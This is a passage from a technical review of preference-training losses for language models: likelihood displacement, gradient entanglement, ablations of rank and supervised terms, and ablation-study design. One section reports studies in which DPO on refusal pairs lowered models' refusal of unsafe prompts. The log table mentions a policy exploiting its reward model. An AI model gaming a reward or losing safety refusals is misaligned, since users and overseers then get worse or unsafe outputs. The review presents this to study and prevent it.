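With a stop-gradient, the rank term never lowers a candidate's score directly. For each violated pair, it amounts to a small step of supervised fine-tuning on the better candidate. The natural comparison is therefore rejection sampling fine-tuning (RFT), which adds the model's own correct solutions to the training data and uses no ranking loss.

| Model | Reference solutions only (%) | RFT (%) | Ranking loss with lower bound (%) |
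|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 20.82 | 25.09 | 26.08 |
| LLaMA-13B | 24.12 | 28.21 | 28.97 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 24.08 | 28.25 | 29.05 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 30.28 | 34.53 | 35.48 |
| Average | 24.83 | 29.02 | 29.90 |

RFT alone achieves more than four fifths of the improvement. The ranking loss adds 0.88 points on average, or about eight test problems. For LLaMA-7B, the difference of 0.99 is smaller than the standard deviation across training runs, which was above 1 for both methods. The ranking loss scored higher than RFT on all four models, so a small real benefit is plausible, though the search for $\beta$ may account for part of the lead. RRHF with the stop-gradient was only 0.44 points, or four problems, ahead of RFT.

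Wang and colleagues also tested their protected losses on three reasoning datasets with solutions labelled only as correct or incorrect. Averaged over the datasets, these losses scored between 0.16 points below RFT and 0.61 points above it. For tasks with checkable answers, it therefore makes sense to try fine-tuning on correct answers first and add a rank term only if it improves the results.

These results come from small models, and mathematics is an especially strict test. The same loss may have improved dialogue but ruined arithmetic because a dialogue model that loses one good reply often has many others, while most changes to a correct solution make it wrong.

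### Where the probability goes

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied which responses gain probability when likelihood displacement makes the preferred ones less probable. They call displacement benign if the probability moves to responses that are just as good, such as "yes" in place of "Yes", and catastrophic if it moves to much worse ones.

The preferred answer can lose probability even when training uses one prompt and one-token answers. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned models to give a preferred answer, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt, repeating this for ten prompts. When OLMo-1B, a small open model, was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the answers that gained the most. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure"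 fell from 0.98 to 0.39, while "No" and "Never" became more likely.

The way a model chooses its next token explains this. The network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, called the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own list, and a token becomes more probable as the inner product of the two lists (the sum of the products of matching entries) grows. A DPO step moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's.

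Suppose "No" has the numbers (1, 0.2), "Never" has (1.2, −0.5) and "Yes" has (−1, 0.5). The first entry roughly represents negation, which "No" and "Never" share. Subtracting "Never" from "No" gives (−0.2, 0.7), which cancels the shared negation and leaves the first entry slightly negative. The inner product of this direction is −0.59 with "Never", −0.06 with "No" and 0.55 with "Yes". The step therefore widens the gap between "No" and "Never", as DPO intends, but it raises "Yes" most. Training also changes the tokens' own numbers, which works against this effect, so displacement occurs only when the similarity is strong enough.

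For longer responses, the similarity of the hidden embeddings along the whole text matters too. Razin and colleagues measure it with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^{+}, H^{-} \rangle - \|H^{+}\|^2.$$

$H^{+}$ and $H^{-}$ are the sums of the hidden embeddings over the preferred and rejected responses. A higher score means the model represents the two responses more similarly. The score takes little compute to calculate before training because the model processes each pair only once.

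Researchers tested the score by training models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs that differed in CHES score. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in the lowest-scoring groups. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement; two responses can share few words and still have similar representations in the model.

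### Models that stopped refusing

Displacement can also undo safety training. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT write two responses to each unsafe prompt in a set. They ranked refusals above compliant answers and used a reward model to break ties. Both models already refused most of the prompts, so in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals.

After DPO training on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops on unseen prompts were similar. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but pushing down one refusal in favour of another weakened the tendency to refuse that both shared.

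Damage may not be the usual result of preference training, since Razin and colleagues point to its many successes in general instruction-following, where displacement is probably often benign.

### Gradient entanglement

Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, a different team from RRHF's developers, explain the same problem through gradients. Let $g_w$ be the gradient of the preferred response's log-probability, which is the direction of weight change that raises it fastest, and let $g_l$ be the same for the rejected response. One small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

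$$\Delta \log \pi_w \approx C\big(\|g_w\|^2 - \langle g_w, g_l\rangle\big), \qquad \Delta \log \pi_l \approx C\big(\langle g_w, g_l\rangle - \|g_l\|^2\big),$$

where $C$ is a positive number that depends on the step size, $\beta$ and the current loss. The inner product $\langle g_w, g_l\rangle$ appears in both formulas, so neither response moves independently of the other. Yuan and colleagues call this gradient entanglement. The preferred response rises only if the inner product is smaller than $\|g_w\|^2$, and the rejected response falls only if it is smaller than $\|g_l\|^2$.

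Suppose $\|g_w\|^2 = 4$ and $\|g_l\|^2 = 9$. With an inner product of 2, the preferred response rises by 2 and the rejected one falls by 7, in units of $C$. With an inner product of 5, the preferred response falls by 1 and the rejected one by 4. The gap grows by 9 in the first case and by 3 in the second, so the loss improves in both. If the preferred response had the larger gradient, both responses could rise. Yuan and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, which explains why both usually fall.

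Shared wording increases the inner product. Yuan and colleagues trained GPT-2 to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were just "Positive" and "Negative", the correct one became more probable. When both continued with the same words, such as "sentiment based on my judgement", the correct response became less probable, and its probability fell further when the shared ending was longer. The two responses' gradients pointed in opposite directions on the contrasting words but were often nearly identical on the shared words.

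The formula is only approximate, and the inner products are more useful for explaining the problem than for predicting it. In the experiments with shared endings, the measured inner products were small enough that the correct response should have become more likely, but it became less likely. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the approximation, which holds only for very small steps, was too loose. Their proof that one-token responses are safe also assumes that the hidden embeddings stay fixed. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, training changed the embeddings, and displacement occurred even with one-token answers.

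### What a supervised term can prevent

In the entanglement formula, a supervised term strengthens the preferred response's gradient relative to the rejected one's. In the example with an inner product of 5, multiplying the pull of $g_w$ by 1.5 makes the preferred response rise by 1 and the rejected one fall by 1.5. Multiplying it by 2 makes the preferred response rise by 3, but the rejected one also rises by 1. The supervised term can therefore stop the preferred response from falling, but the responses remain entangled, and giving the term too much weight can raise both.

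For the pair A–D, RRHF's rank term alone raises A only if the inner product is below $0.4\|g_A\|^2$, where 0.4 is D's length divided by A's. Adding a supervised term averaged over A's 50 tokens doubles the coefficient to 0.8. Summing the supervised term over those tokens instead raises the coefficient to 20.4, so A would almost certainly rise.

Experiments on Reddit summaries are consistent with this analysis. Yuan and colleagues found that the preferred summaries became more probable under RRHF, SLiC-HF and CPO, all of which have a supervised term. Under DPO, the preferred and rejected summaries both became less probable.

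In the refusal experiment, adding a supervised term to DPO prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering the data worked better. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores, the refusal rate rose well above its starting level. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate fell again. The filter mostly removed pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers, which were the least informative about when to refuse. Discarding at least 85% of the data is practical only when new pairs are easy to collect.

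On GSM8K-RANK, RRHF collapsed even though every run included fine-tuning on the reference solutions. The supervised term likely protected only those solutions, so correct solutions worded differently became less probable. A supervised term is therefore a weaker safeguard when a prompt has many good answers and training imitates only one. Imitating several correct solutions, as RFT does, protects more of them.

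### DPOP and other remedies

Pal and colleagues designed DPOP, a 2024 variant of DPO, to add protection only when the preferred response needs it. In the notation used earlier for DPO, and following the version that Yuan and colleagues give, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPOP}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)\big] - \lambda \max\big(0,\; -\Delta(y_w)\big)\Big).$$

The added penalty is zero when the preferred response is at least as probable under the trained model as under the reference model. Otherwise, the penalty grows with the shortfall.

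Suppose training lowers A's total log-probability from −60 to −62 and D's from −20 to −30. With $\beta = 0.1$, the DPO loss falls from 0.69 to 0.37 even though A has become less likely. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the DPOP loss rises to 0.80, because the penalty for lowering A outweighs the gain from widening the gap.

A supervised term keeps raising the probability of its target throughout training, while DPOP's penalty switches off once the preferred response's probability has recovered. This avoids some unnecessary imitation, but DPOP needs a reference model. In the Reddit experiments, the preferred summaries became more probable under DPOP. However, DPOP protects only the preferred response in each pair, so it shares a potential weakness with a supervised term when there are many other good answers.

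Yuan and colleagues outline two further designs. One divides each response's gradient by the gradient's norm before combining them, so that a larger rejected gradient can't lower the preferred response's probability. In the numerical example, the preferred response's probability would then rise and the rejected one's would fall. This requires computing the two gradients separately, which adds computation. The other design learns which tokens distinguish the two responses and applies the preference loss only to those.

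*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* uses a more recent remedy, a term that preserves probability mass. It also changes how DPO scores responses, so the term alone may not explain its smaller performance drops on general tests.

### What to log during training

The loss and the score gap can both improve while the model deteriorates, so the log-probabilities of the best and worst candidates need to be plotted separately. Computing them on a fixed set of held-out prompts makes the curves comparable over time. It also helps to track the policy's perplexity on good responses that it never trains on. On GSM8K-RANK, this would have shown early that other correct solutions were losing probability.

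The only way to tell whether the model still works is to generate answers and check them. Two hundred test problems are enough to detect a drop as large as RRHF's, from 21% to 8%, because the standard error with that many problems is about three points. Detecting smaller changes takes more problems or repeated runs. Reading a few dozen answers at each checkpoint will also catch repetition and empty politeness that may not be visible in the averages.

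| Pattern in the logs | What it suggests | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Best candidates rise, worst fall, task accuracy holds or improves | Training is working as intended | Continue, and keep checking generated answers |
| Best and worst both fall while the gap grows | Likelihood displacement | Read new answers to see what has gained probability, then strengthen the supervised term or remove pairs with high CHES scores |
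| Best and worst both rise | The supervised term is lifting similar responses together | Reduce its weight if the worst responses are harmful |
| Best candidates rise, but perplexity on unseen good responses also rises | The policy is losing good answers outside its training targets | Imitate several good responses per prompt, or use a stop-gradient on worse candidates |
| Ranking accuracy rises while task accuracy falls | The rank term is damaging generation, as on GSM8K-RANK | Return to an earlier checkpoint and use a stop-gradient, or remove the rank term |
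| Answers keep getting longer while the loss falls | Length bias in the ranking or scores, or repetitive text | Compare the lengths of best and worst candidates, and check the length normalisation |
| Reward rises while answers become alike or empty | The policy is exploiting the reward model, as in online RRHF | Score the answers with a second reward model, and add a KL penalty if sampling is online |

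## What happens when the rank or supervised term is removed

Training logs can reveal damage, but measuring a term's contribution requires a second training run without that term. Removing the rank term from RRHF leaves ordinary fine-tuning on the best candidate, while removing the supervised term leaves training on the ranking alone.

### Fine-tuning on the best candidate alone

Yuan and colleagues removed RRHF's rank term in one setting, where they trained Alpaca on the dataset's pair of responses and on its own samples, drawn by ordinary beam search. Removing the term lowered the average reward from −1.03 to −1.14 and hardly changed perplexity, which went from 14.37 to 14.74.

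Alpaca scored −1.18 before this training. Training it only to imitate the best candidate raised its score by 0.04, and adding the rank term raised it by another 0.11. The best candidates averaged −1.00, so the model came close to them only when it also learned from the worse candidates. At least in this setting, RRHF therefore needs the rank term to work as a best-of-n learner.

The result comes from a single comparison, but the gap of 0.11 is larger than the usual variation between runs. Three runs of a similar setting, with diverse beam search, scored −1.01, −1.02 and −1.05. A more serious limitation is that the same reward model ranked the training candidates and scored the results. No human judges compared the two versions, so the experiment shows only that the rank term raises a policy's score from that reward model.

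Wombat, the RRHF model trained on ChatGPT's ratings, scored 612 on the 80 questions of the Vicuna test set, while a version of Alpaca fine-tuned on ChatGPT's responses scored 574. This comparison is less controlled because the data differed as well as the loss, with Wombat imitating the highest-rated of five responses.

The evidence from SLiC-HF is stronger. Zhao and colleagues further trained a 770-million-parameter summariser in several ways after SFT. The percentages below show how often their ranking model preferred the summariser's output to the human-written references.

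| Further training | Preferred to reference (%) | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.96 | 23.6 |
| SFT on summaries that human judges preferred | 51.65 | 31.2 |
| SFT on the best of eight own summaries | 65.43 | 28.3 |
| SLiC-HF, imitating the best own summary | 85.51 | 37.5 |
| SLiC-HF, imitating the human reference | 86.21 | 38.0 |

When both runs imitate the policy's best summary, adding the rank term to fine-tuning raises the result by about 20 points, from 65.43% to 85.51%. The gain is also about 20 points when an ordinary reward model does the ranking, from 63.24% to 83.52%. The best SLiC-HF result, 86.21%, is 21 points above the best result from fine-tuning alone, but that comparison is less fair because the two runs imitate different texts.

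The ranking model had also chosen the training pairs, but people checked the result. For 100 posts, raters saw four summaries side by side and picked the best. They chose SLiC-HF's 73% of the time, the human reference 13%, and the fine-tuned model's 5%. SLiC-HF's summaries were about nine words longer than the fine-tuned model's, which could have influenced the raters. But the raters also gave SLiC-HF higher ratings when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

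### A conflicting result for RRHF

Song and colleagues' comparison of RRHF and PRO on LLaMA-7B also included fine-tuning on the top response. They used one reward model to rank the candidates and another to score the results.

| Training | Reward, third response from Alpaca | Reward, third response from ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best response | 57.66 | 63.83 |
| RRHF | 55.39 | 63.12 |
| PRO | 58.72 | 67.97 |

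PRO's ranking loss raised the overall reward by about four points with ChatGPT's responses but only about one with Alpaca's. Almost all of the gain with Alpaca's responses came from the harmlessness prompts, where the reward rose from 59.24 to 62.60. The reward changed by less than 0.4 points on the three sets of helpfulness prompts.

RRHF did worse than fine-tuning on the best response in both settings, which conflicts with the ablation in the RRHF paper. One possible reason is that a separate reward model did the scoring. If RRHF's rank term partly trains a policy to fit the peculiarities of the model that ranks the candidates, its benefit would shrink under a different scoring model. The starting model and the candidates also differed, and Song and colleagues may have tuned RRHF less carefully than their own method. On the original pairs, RRHF beat fine-tuning on the preferred response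 by 52.25 to 48.83, so its rank term had some benefit even under the separate reward model.

These comparisons are stronger evidence for including some rank term than for using RRHF's version of it. In the GSM8K-RANK experiments, RRHF's rank term badly damaged mathematical ability, which is another reason to doubt that version.

### Training on the rank term alone

BRIO is the clearest case of a model that needs its supervised term. Liu and colleagues varied the weight on the rank term while keeping cross-entropy on the human-written summary. On CNN/DailyMail, ROUGE-1 rose from 44.29 with no rank term to 46.01 at a weight of 1 and 47.78 at 100, then fell to 46.83 at 1,000. When they removed cross-entropy, the model could no longer write summaries.

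Liu and colleagues still list a score of 47.28 for the model trained on the rank term alone, but it got that score by choosing among candidate summaries written by the original BART, so the small drop doesn't measure how well it writes. On New York Times articles, choosing among BART's candidates scored 55.98, barely above BART's own 55.78, while the model trained with both terms wrote summaries that scored 57.75. Liu and colleagues give no score for summaries written by the rank-only model, so it is unknown how much its writing got worse.

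The model still summarised well with a weight of 1,000 on the rank term, so even a relatively weak supervised term can preserve the ability to write. The two terms are less imbalanced than that weight suggests, though, because of BRIO's length penalty.

The results for PRO are more complicated. Song and colleagues removed the supervised term on three versions of their data, then removed PRO's temperatures as well.

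| Responses for each prompt | Version of PRO | BLEU | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset pair | Full | 21.54 | 55.35 |
| | No supervised term | 9.85 | 53.25 |
| | No supervised term or temperatures | 5.14 | 46.17 |
| Dataset pair and one from Alpaca | Full | 22.11 | 58.72 |
| | No supervised term | 18.29 | 59.71 |
| | No supervised term or temperatures | 2.05 | 32.33 |
| Dataset pair and one from ChatGPT | Full | 23.07 | 67.97 |
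| | No supervised term | 21.84 | 67.84 |
| | No supervised term or temperatures | 6.25 | 43.16 |

On the original pairs, removing the supervised term cut BLEU by more than half but lowered the reward by only two points. With Alpaca's responses added, removing the term lowered BLEU but raised the reward slightly.

### Why BLEU and reward disagree

BLEU measures how much of a generated text also appears in a reference text. The score is the geometric mean of the shares of single words and of two-, three- and four-word sequences that match. A text shorter than the reference loses points.

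Suppose the reference is "soak the shirt in cold water" and the model writes "soak the shirt in white vinegar". Four of the six words match, along with three of five two-word sequences, two of four three-word sequences and one of three four-word sequences. The BLEU score is therefore 51 out of 100, although vinegar may work just as well.

A low BLEU score can mean that the text is broken, too short or a good answer in different words. SLiC-HF's rank term lowered ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap, from 35.39 to 34.69, yet human raters strongly preferred the summaries. A reward model, by contrast, scores the content and tone of a response but may fail to penalise clumsy or incomplete text. PRO's ranking loss trains directly on a reward model's scores.

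The supervised term also has a built-in advantage on BLEU. On the original pairs, it trains the policy to reproduce dataset responses, and the test references are presumably responses of the same kind. Removing the term should therefore reduce overlap with the references somewhat, even if the answers remain good.

This probably doesn't explain the whole drop on the original pairs. LLaMA scored 13.13 BLEU before any training, so a score of 9.85 means less overlap than the untrained model produced. The average reward also combines two opposite changes. Without the supervised term, the reward on harmlessness prompts rose from 62.96 to 67.20, while on one set of helpfulness prompts it fell from 59.02 to 49.33, probably because a brief or vague reply can be harmless but is seldom helpful.

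With ChatGPT's responses added, removing the supervised term lowered BLEU by only 1.2 points and barely reduced reward. PRO's temperatures probably compensated for much of its absence, since BLEU and reward both fell sharply when Song and colleagues removed the temperatures too. On the data with Alpaca's responses, the policy trained without either scored a reward of 32.33, below the 38.94 of untrained LLaMA.

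### Adding a supervised term to DPO

DPO has no supervised term, so the usual experiment adds one and compares the result with plain DPO. Pang, Yuan and colleagues did this in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* and also tested the supervised term alone. They trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on its own solutions to the GSM8K training problems. The model solved 55.6% of the test problems before training. After one round, it solved 73.1% with both terms, 65.2% with only the supervised term and 61.8% with only DPO.

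The terms added about 10 and 6 points when used separately and 17.5 when used together. Applying them in sequence worked less well than combining them, as the model solved only 60.3% of problems when Pang and colleagues fine-tuned it on the correct solutions and then applied plain DPO. GSM8K has more than a thousand test problems, so differences of this size are unlikely to be due to chance, and the final answers can be checked without a reward model. However, the results come from a single model family and cover only reasoning problems, where the correct solutions are worth imitating.

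The result was similar for translation. Xu and colleagues took a model that had already been through SFT and trained it with each half of CPO's loss separately. Either half alone produced worse translations than the full loss, so the supervised half was still useful after the earlier fine-tuning.

Meng and colleagues found that adding an SFT loss to SimPO lowered the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 but substantially improved results on GSM8K.

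A small supervised weight also worked best in more recent work on AlpacaEval 2. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a search over five weights, from 0.01 to 0.5, for an SFT loss added to DPO, in which 0.03 performed best. At 0.5, the supervised term was about as large as the DPO term at the start of training, so at 0.03 it was roughly one sixteenth as large. The search did not include a weight of zero, so it shows that a strong supervised term did worse than a weak one on this test, but not that a weak one was better than none.

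*Rethinking DPO* (2025) suggests why a supervised term might both help and hurt. It analyzes the gradients and finds that the term can correct DPO's tendency to lower the probability of preferred responses, but only when its weight is large enough to dominate the update. At that weight, training moves the policy away from the reference model and increases the risk of overfitting. This trade-off matters most when the preferred responses are poor examples of what the policy should write.

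### Mixed Preference Optimization and images

Wang, Chen and colleagues developed MPO to address problems with visual reasoning. They found that DPO and its variants did little to improve a model's step-by-step answers about images, but that adding a supervised term to those losses did improve the answers. The supervised term may help because the model learns something from imitating a complete chain of correct steps that it doesn't learn from a comparison between two finished answers.

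A later test on a stronger model gave a less favourable result. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, a model for images and text. They wrote a rubric for each image and question, listing what a good answer should contain, and a judge model used it to score the policy's own responses. They compared DPO with a simplified MPO, which is DPO plus a supervised term on the preferred response.

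The supervised term made results worse in most task domains. Yu and colleagues suggest it makes training more stable but causes overfitting on easy examples. Their main recipe sets the term's weight to zero.

Counting was an exception. The starting model often stated a total before counting the objects one by one, which lowered its accuracy. The preferred responses were drawn from the model's own better samples, and the supervised term trained the policy to answer more like them. DPO alone may correct such a habit more slowly, because it can reduce its loss just by making the worse response less likely.

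The comparison by domain uses each method's greatest gain, so luck may have influenced some of the differences. It also tests DPO plus imitation, without the part of the original MPO that rates each response separately. It therefore doesn't directly contradict the earlier finding, but it suggests that a stronger starting model gains less from the supervised term.

Yu and colleagues also trained the same model on preference data collected for a different model family, InternVL. They compared plain DPO, the simplified MPO, and SFT on the preferred responses followed by DPO. SFT followed by DPO was the most stable, with the lowest final loss and the highest accuracy at ordering the pairs. MPO's loss fell quickly, then more slowly, then faster again. They think the model first had to adapt to the format of the new responses before it could learn from the preferences.

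The supervised term in that experiment had a weight of only 0.001, but DPO's $\beta$ was also 0.001, so the weights were less lopsided than they look. DPO's initial push on each token of the preferred response is $\beta/2$, or 0.0005. The supervised loss was a sum over tokens, so its push was 0.001, twice as strong. Yu and colleagues compared only loss and ordering accuracy, so the experiment is better evidence of how smoothly the methods train than of which one produces the better model.

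*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) reports the effect of removing either stage of a two-stage method, which trains a pretrained image-and-text model with a form of SFT and then a modified DPO. On MMMU, a test of questions about images from many academic subjects, accuracy was 74.6% with both stages, 71.8% without SFT and 72.9% without preference training. On MMBench, a broader test, the figures were 89.6%, 86.3% and 86.7%. Removing either stage lowered accuracy by about the same amount. But a model that skips a stage also gets less training, and the experiment doesn't show whether the two losses would work as well in one combined stage.

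### A supervised term without pairs

Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on single responses labelled good or bad, rather than on pairs, and scores each against a common baseline. Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *PIPA*, tested whether an extra SFT loss would help KTO and their own method, PIPA-M. They trained 7-billion-parameter mathematics models on solutions labelled correct or incorrect, after three passes of SFT on the correct ones, and gave the added loss a weight of 1.

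The added loss helped KTO more than it helped PIPA-M, but KTO with the added loss still did worse than PIPA-M. In the main experiments with DeepSeek's model and unpaired data, KTO had solved 76.04% of problems in GSM8K and 46.72% in the harder MATH dataset, compared with 79.08% and 51.04% for PIPA-M.

Wang and colleagues explain the difference by saying that their method has a sound theoretical basis and needs no additions. The formulas suggest a simpler explanation. For a correct solution, PIPA-M minimises

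$$-\sum_t \log \frac{f_t\, g_t}{p_t} = -\sum_t \log f_t - \sum_t \log g_t + \sum_t \log p_t.$$

Here $f_t$ is the policy's probability for the next token, $g_t$ is its estimate that the solution so far is correct, and $p_t$ is the next token's probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The first sum on the right is the SFT loss on the correct solution. PIPA-M therefore already has a supervised term, and adding another mostly increases that term's weight.

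The weight KTO puts on raising a correct solution's probability depends on how probable the solution currently is. Leaving out the constant $\beta$, this weight is $\sigma(z)(1-\sigma(z))$, where $z$ is the solution's score minus the baseline. It is 0.25 when the score equals the baseline but only 0.007 when the score is 5 below it. If training makes a correct solution much less probable, KTO therefore does little to reverse the drop. An SFT loss keeps the same weight however improbable the solution becomes, which would explain why KTO benefited more from it.

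The same study gives some reason to doubt that supervised terms work by keeping correct solutions probable. Under DPO, correct solutions became less probable during training. Wang and colleagues prevented this without a supervised term by labelling each step of the incorrect solutions and stopping training from lowering the probability of the correct steps. The correct solutions then became more probable, but accuracy hardly changed. The DeepSeek model went from 68.39% to 68.54% on GSM8K and from 46.94% to 46.96% on MATH. The Qwen model lost about one point on GSM8K and gained 0.6 points on MATH.

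Keeping correct solutions probable was not enough to improve results in that experiment. In Pang and colleagues' work, the supervised term added 11 points, so it may do more than prevent correct solutions from becoming less probable. Imitating a correct solution teaches the policy which token to write at every step, including steps shared by the correct and incorrect solutions, which contribute little to the comparison.

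### Losses that remain with the term in place

Including a supervised term doesn't protect every ability. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, Yuan (2026), an independent researcher not on the RRHF team, trained Qwen3.5-4B on questions about company filings. The loss was DPO on average log-probabilities plus an SFT loss with a weight of 0.5. Yuan repeated the training eight times and tested three tasks with 160 questions each.

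Performance dropped by only 0.55 points on extracting a company's ticker, a section number and a date from a passage, and by 3.52 points on writing a tool call in a fixed format. Accuracy on the third task, sorting questions into one of five categories, fell by 30 points.

The responses covered by the supervised term stayed close to their starting probability, apparently because of that term. Over 96% of the growth in the gap came from rejected responses becoming less probable. However, the correct category labels lost an average of 1.47 in log-probability per token, which cuts a typical token's probability to 23% of its former value.

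The preference data contained no sorting questions. In more than two thirds of the training pairs, the preferred response was an analysis of around 200 words, while the sorting task required only a label. The supervised term may therefore have helped preserve the quality of long answers while making short ones worse. Yuan did not train a version without the term, so it is unclear whether it limited the damage or added to it.

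### How the results vary

The table lists the studies that removed a term or trained with and without it. A dash means the study did not include that version.

| Study | Starting model and task | Both terms | No rank term | No supervised term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues, RRHF | Alpaca-7B, dialogue | Reward −1.03 | −1.14 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues, SLiC-HF | T5 (770M) after SFT, summaries | 85.51% preferred | 65.43% | – |
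| Liu and colleagues, BRIO | BART, news summaries | ROUGE-1 47.78 | 44.29 | Can no longer write summaries |
| Song and colleagues, PRO, dataset pairs | LLaMA-7B, dialogue | Reward 55.35 | 48.83 | 53.25 |
| The same, with Alpaca's responses | LLaMA-7B, dialogue | Reward 58.72 | 57.66 | 59.71 |
| The same, with ChatGPT's responses | LLaMA-7B, dialogue | Reward 67.97 | 63.83 | 67.84 |
| Pang and colleagues, DPO | Llama-2-70B-Chat, GSM8K | 73.1% solved | 65.2% | 61.8% |
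| Xu and colleagues, CPO | Translation model after SFT | Best | Worse | Worse |
| Meng and colleagues, SimPO | Instructions and GSM8K | Baseline | – | Better on instructions, worse on GSM8K |
| Wang and colleagues, KTO | 7B mathematics models after SFT | Baseline | – | Worse |
| Yu and colleagues, DPO | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B-Instruct, images | Baseline | – | Better in most domains, worse on counting |

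Removing the rank term lowered the score in every study that tried it, except in Song and colleagues' test of their version of RRHF with three responses. Removing the supervised term had much less consistent effects. The task seems to matter most, but the studies also differ in data and model, so any explanation of this variation is tentative.

The supervised term helped with mathematics, counting and translation. Answers in these tasks have to get a long series of details right, and the policy can learn how to do this from a good example. General instructions have many acceptable answers, and imitating one can make the policy less likely to produce others that are just as good. The effect also depends on the judge, because a checker for mathematical answers penalises any slip that changes the result, while a reward model may still give a high score to a dialogue response with damaged wording.

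The source of the data affects both the rank and supervised terms. In SLiC-HF and in Pang and colleagues' work, the rank term helped most when the policy had written the candidates itself. The worse candidates then contain mistakes that the policy actually makes, so learning to avoid them improves its output. When the responses come from other sources, some of the differences between them involve mistakes that the policy would never have made. PRO gained more from ranking ChatGPT's responses than Alpaca's, perhaps because ChatGPT's differed more clearly from the responses already in the dataset.

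The supervised term helps most when the chosen responses are better than what the policy would write, such as correct solutions to problems it often gets wrong.

The starting model explains some of the remaining variation. LLaMA had no training in following instructions, and PRO without a supervised term reduced its overlap with the references. Qwen3-VL already answered well in most domains, so the term helped little except where the model had a recurring fault. But earlier SFT does not make the term redundant. Llama-2-70B-Chat, Xu and colleagues' translation model and the mathematics models trained with KTO had all been through SFT, and all still did better with the supervised term in the preference loss.

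## Designing a test of whether a term is needed

Deleting one term from a loss and retraining shows what that term adds at the current settings of the other terms. Its effect can differ at other settings because all the terms act on the same probabilities. For example, a stronger rank term may cause more damage for a supervised term to prevent.

### Six versions of the loss

A factorial design trains a model with every combination of terms. Switching the rank, margin and supervised terms on or off gives six distinct combinations rather than eight, because the margin is a setting inside the rank term and has no effect without it.

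| Rank term | Margin | Supervised term | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | – | Off | The starting model, with no further training |
| Off | – | On | SFT on the chosen response |
| On | Off | Off | Ranking alone |
| On | Off | On | The combination in RRHF |
| On | On | Off | The combination in SimPO |
| On | On | On | The combination in BRIO and SLiC-HF |

The design gives three estimates of what the supervised term adds: without ranking, with ranking, and with both ranking and a margin. If these estimates differ by more than chance would explain, the terms interact, and the supervised term's contribution can't be summarized as a single number.

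The following figures are invented. They are the percentages of test problems a model solves after training by plain gradient descent, with no margin and the same learning rate throughout.

| Rank weight | Without supervised term | With supervised term |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 55 |
| 0.1 | 58 | 58 |
| 1 | 41 | 64 |

Suppose a developer starts with both terms and a rank weight of 0.1, and the model scores 58. Removing the supervised term doesn't change the score, so the developer drops it. Raising the rank weight to 1 then cuts the score to 41, so the developer goes back to 0.1 and stops there. The developer never trains the best version, which uses both terms with a rank weight of 1 and scores 64. The supervised term adds 23 points at that weight, but the developer tested removing it only at 0.1, so each decision looked sensible.

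The fixed learning rate exaggerates that figure. Without a supervised term, the rank weight multiplies the whole loss, so a weight of 1 with a tenth of the learning rate produces the same updates as a weight of 0.1. Retuning the learning rate would therefore raise the 41 to at least 58. The supervised term would then add at most 6 points, unless retuning also improved the 64. With Adam, the two runs without a supervised term would give nearly the same result even before retuning.

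### Running the test

1. Fix the starting model, the prompts and the ranked candidates.
2. For each of the five versions that need training, try the same number of settings, for example eight, and choose the best on validation prompts.
3. Retrain each version at its best setting with three new random seeds.
4. Compare the results on prompts that played no part in choosing the settings.
5. Keep a term if the best version with it beats the best version without it by more than chance can explain. Otherwise, choose the simpler loss.

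The full test takes 55 training runs. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and each run took three to six hours on eight A100 GPUs. At that rate, 55 runs would take one to two weeks on the same hardware. Testing the margin in a later round reduces the first round to three trained versions and 33 runs.

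### What to retune and what to hold equal

Each version needs its own search over the learning rate and any weights and margins it uses. Leaving out a single setting can greatly affect the results. Gorbatovski and colleagues added DPO's $\beta$ to ORPO and to ASFT, a related loss that treats the preferred and rejected responses separately. Tuning $\beta$ raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 3.5 points for ORPO and 8.3 for ASFT. On Reddit summaries, the gains were 7.0 points for ORPO and 43.4 for ASFT. The best $\beta$ also depends on the task and model. For DPO, it was 0.05 on summaries with a 3-billion-parameter model and 0.003 on general instructions with an 8-billion-parameter one.

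The margin needs retuning along with $\beta$. *ξ-DPO* (2026) analyses why the two are hard to set in SimPO and replaces them with a single setting, taken from a quantile of the score gaps before training.

Losses with more hyperparameters can also get an unfair advantage if they are tuned with more runs. KTO has three, according to *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), while DPO has one. Suppose all settings are equally good and results vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of 5 runs will then score, on average, about 2.3 points above the true average, and the best of 20 about 3.7. Giving each loss the same number of tuning runs and rerunning the winning settings with new seeds removes most of this advantage.

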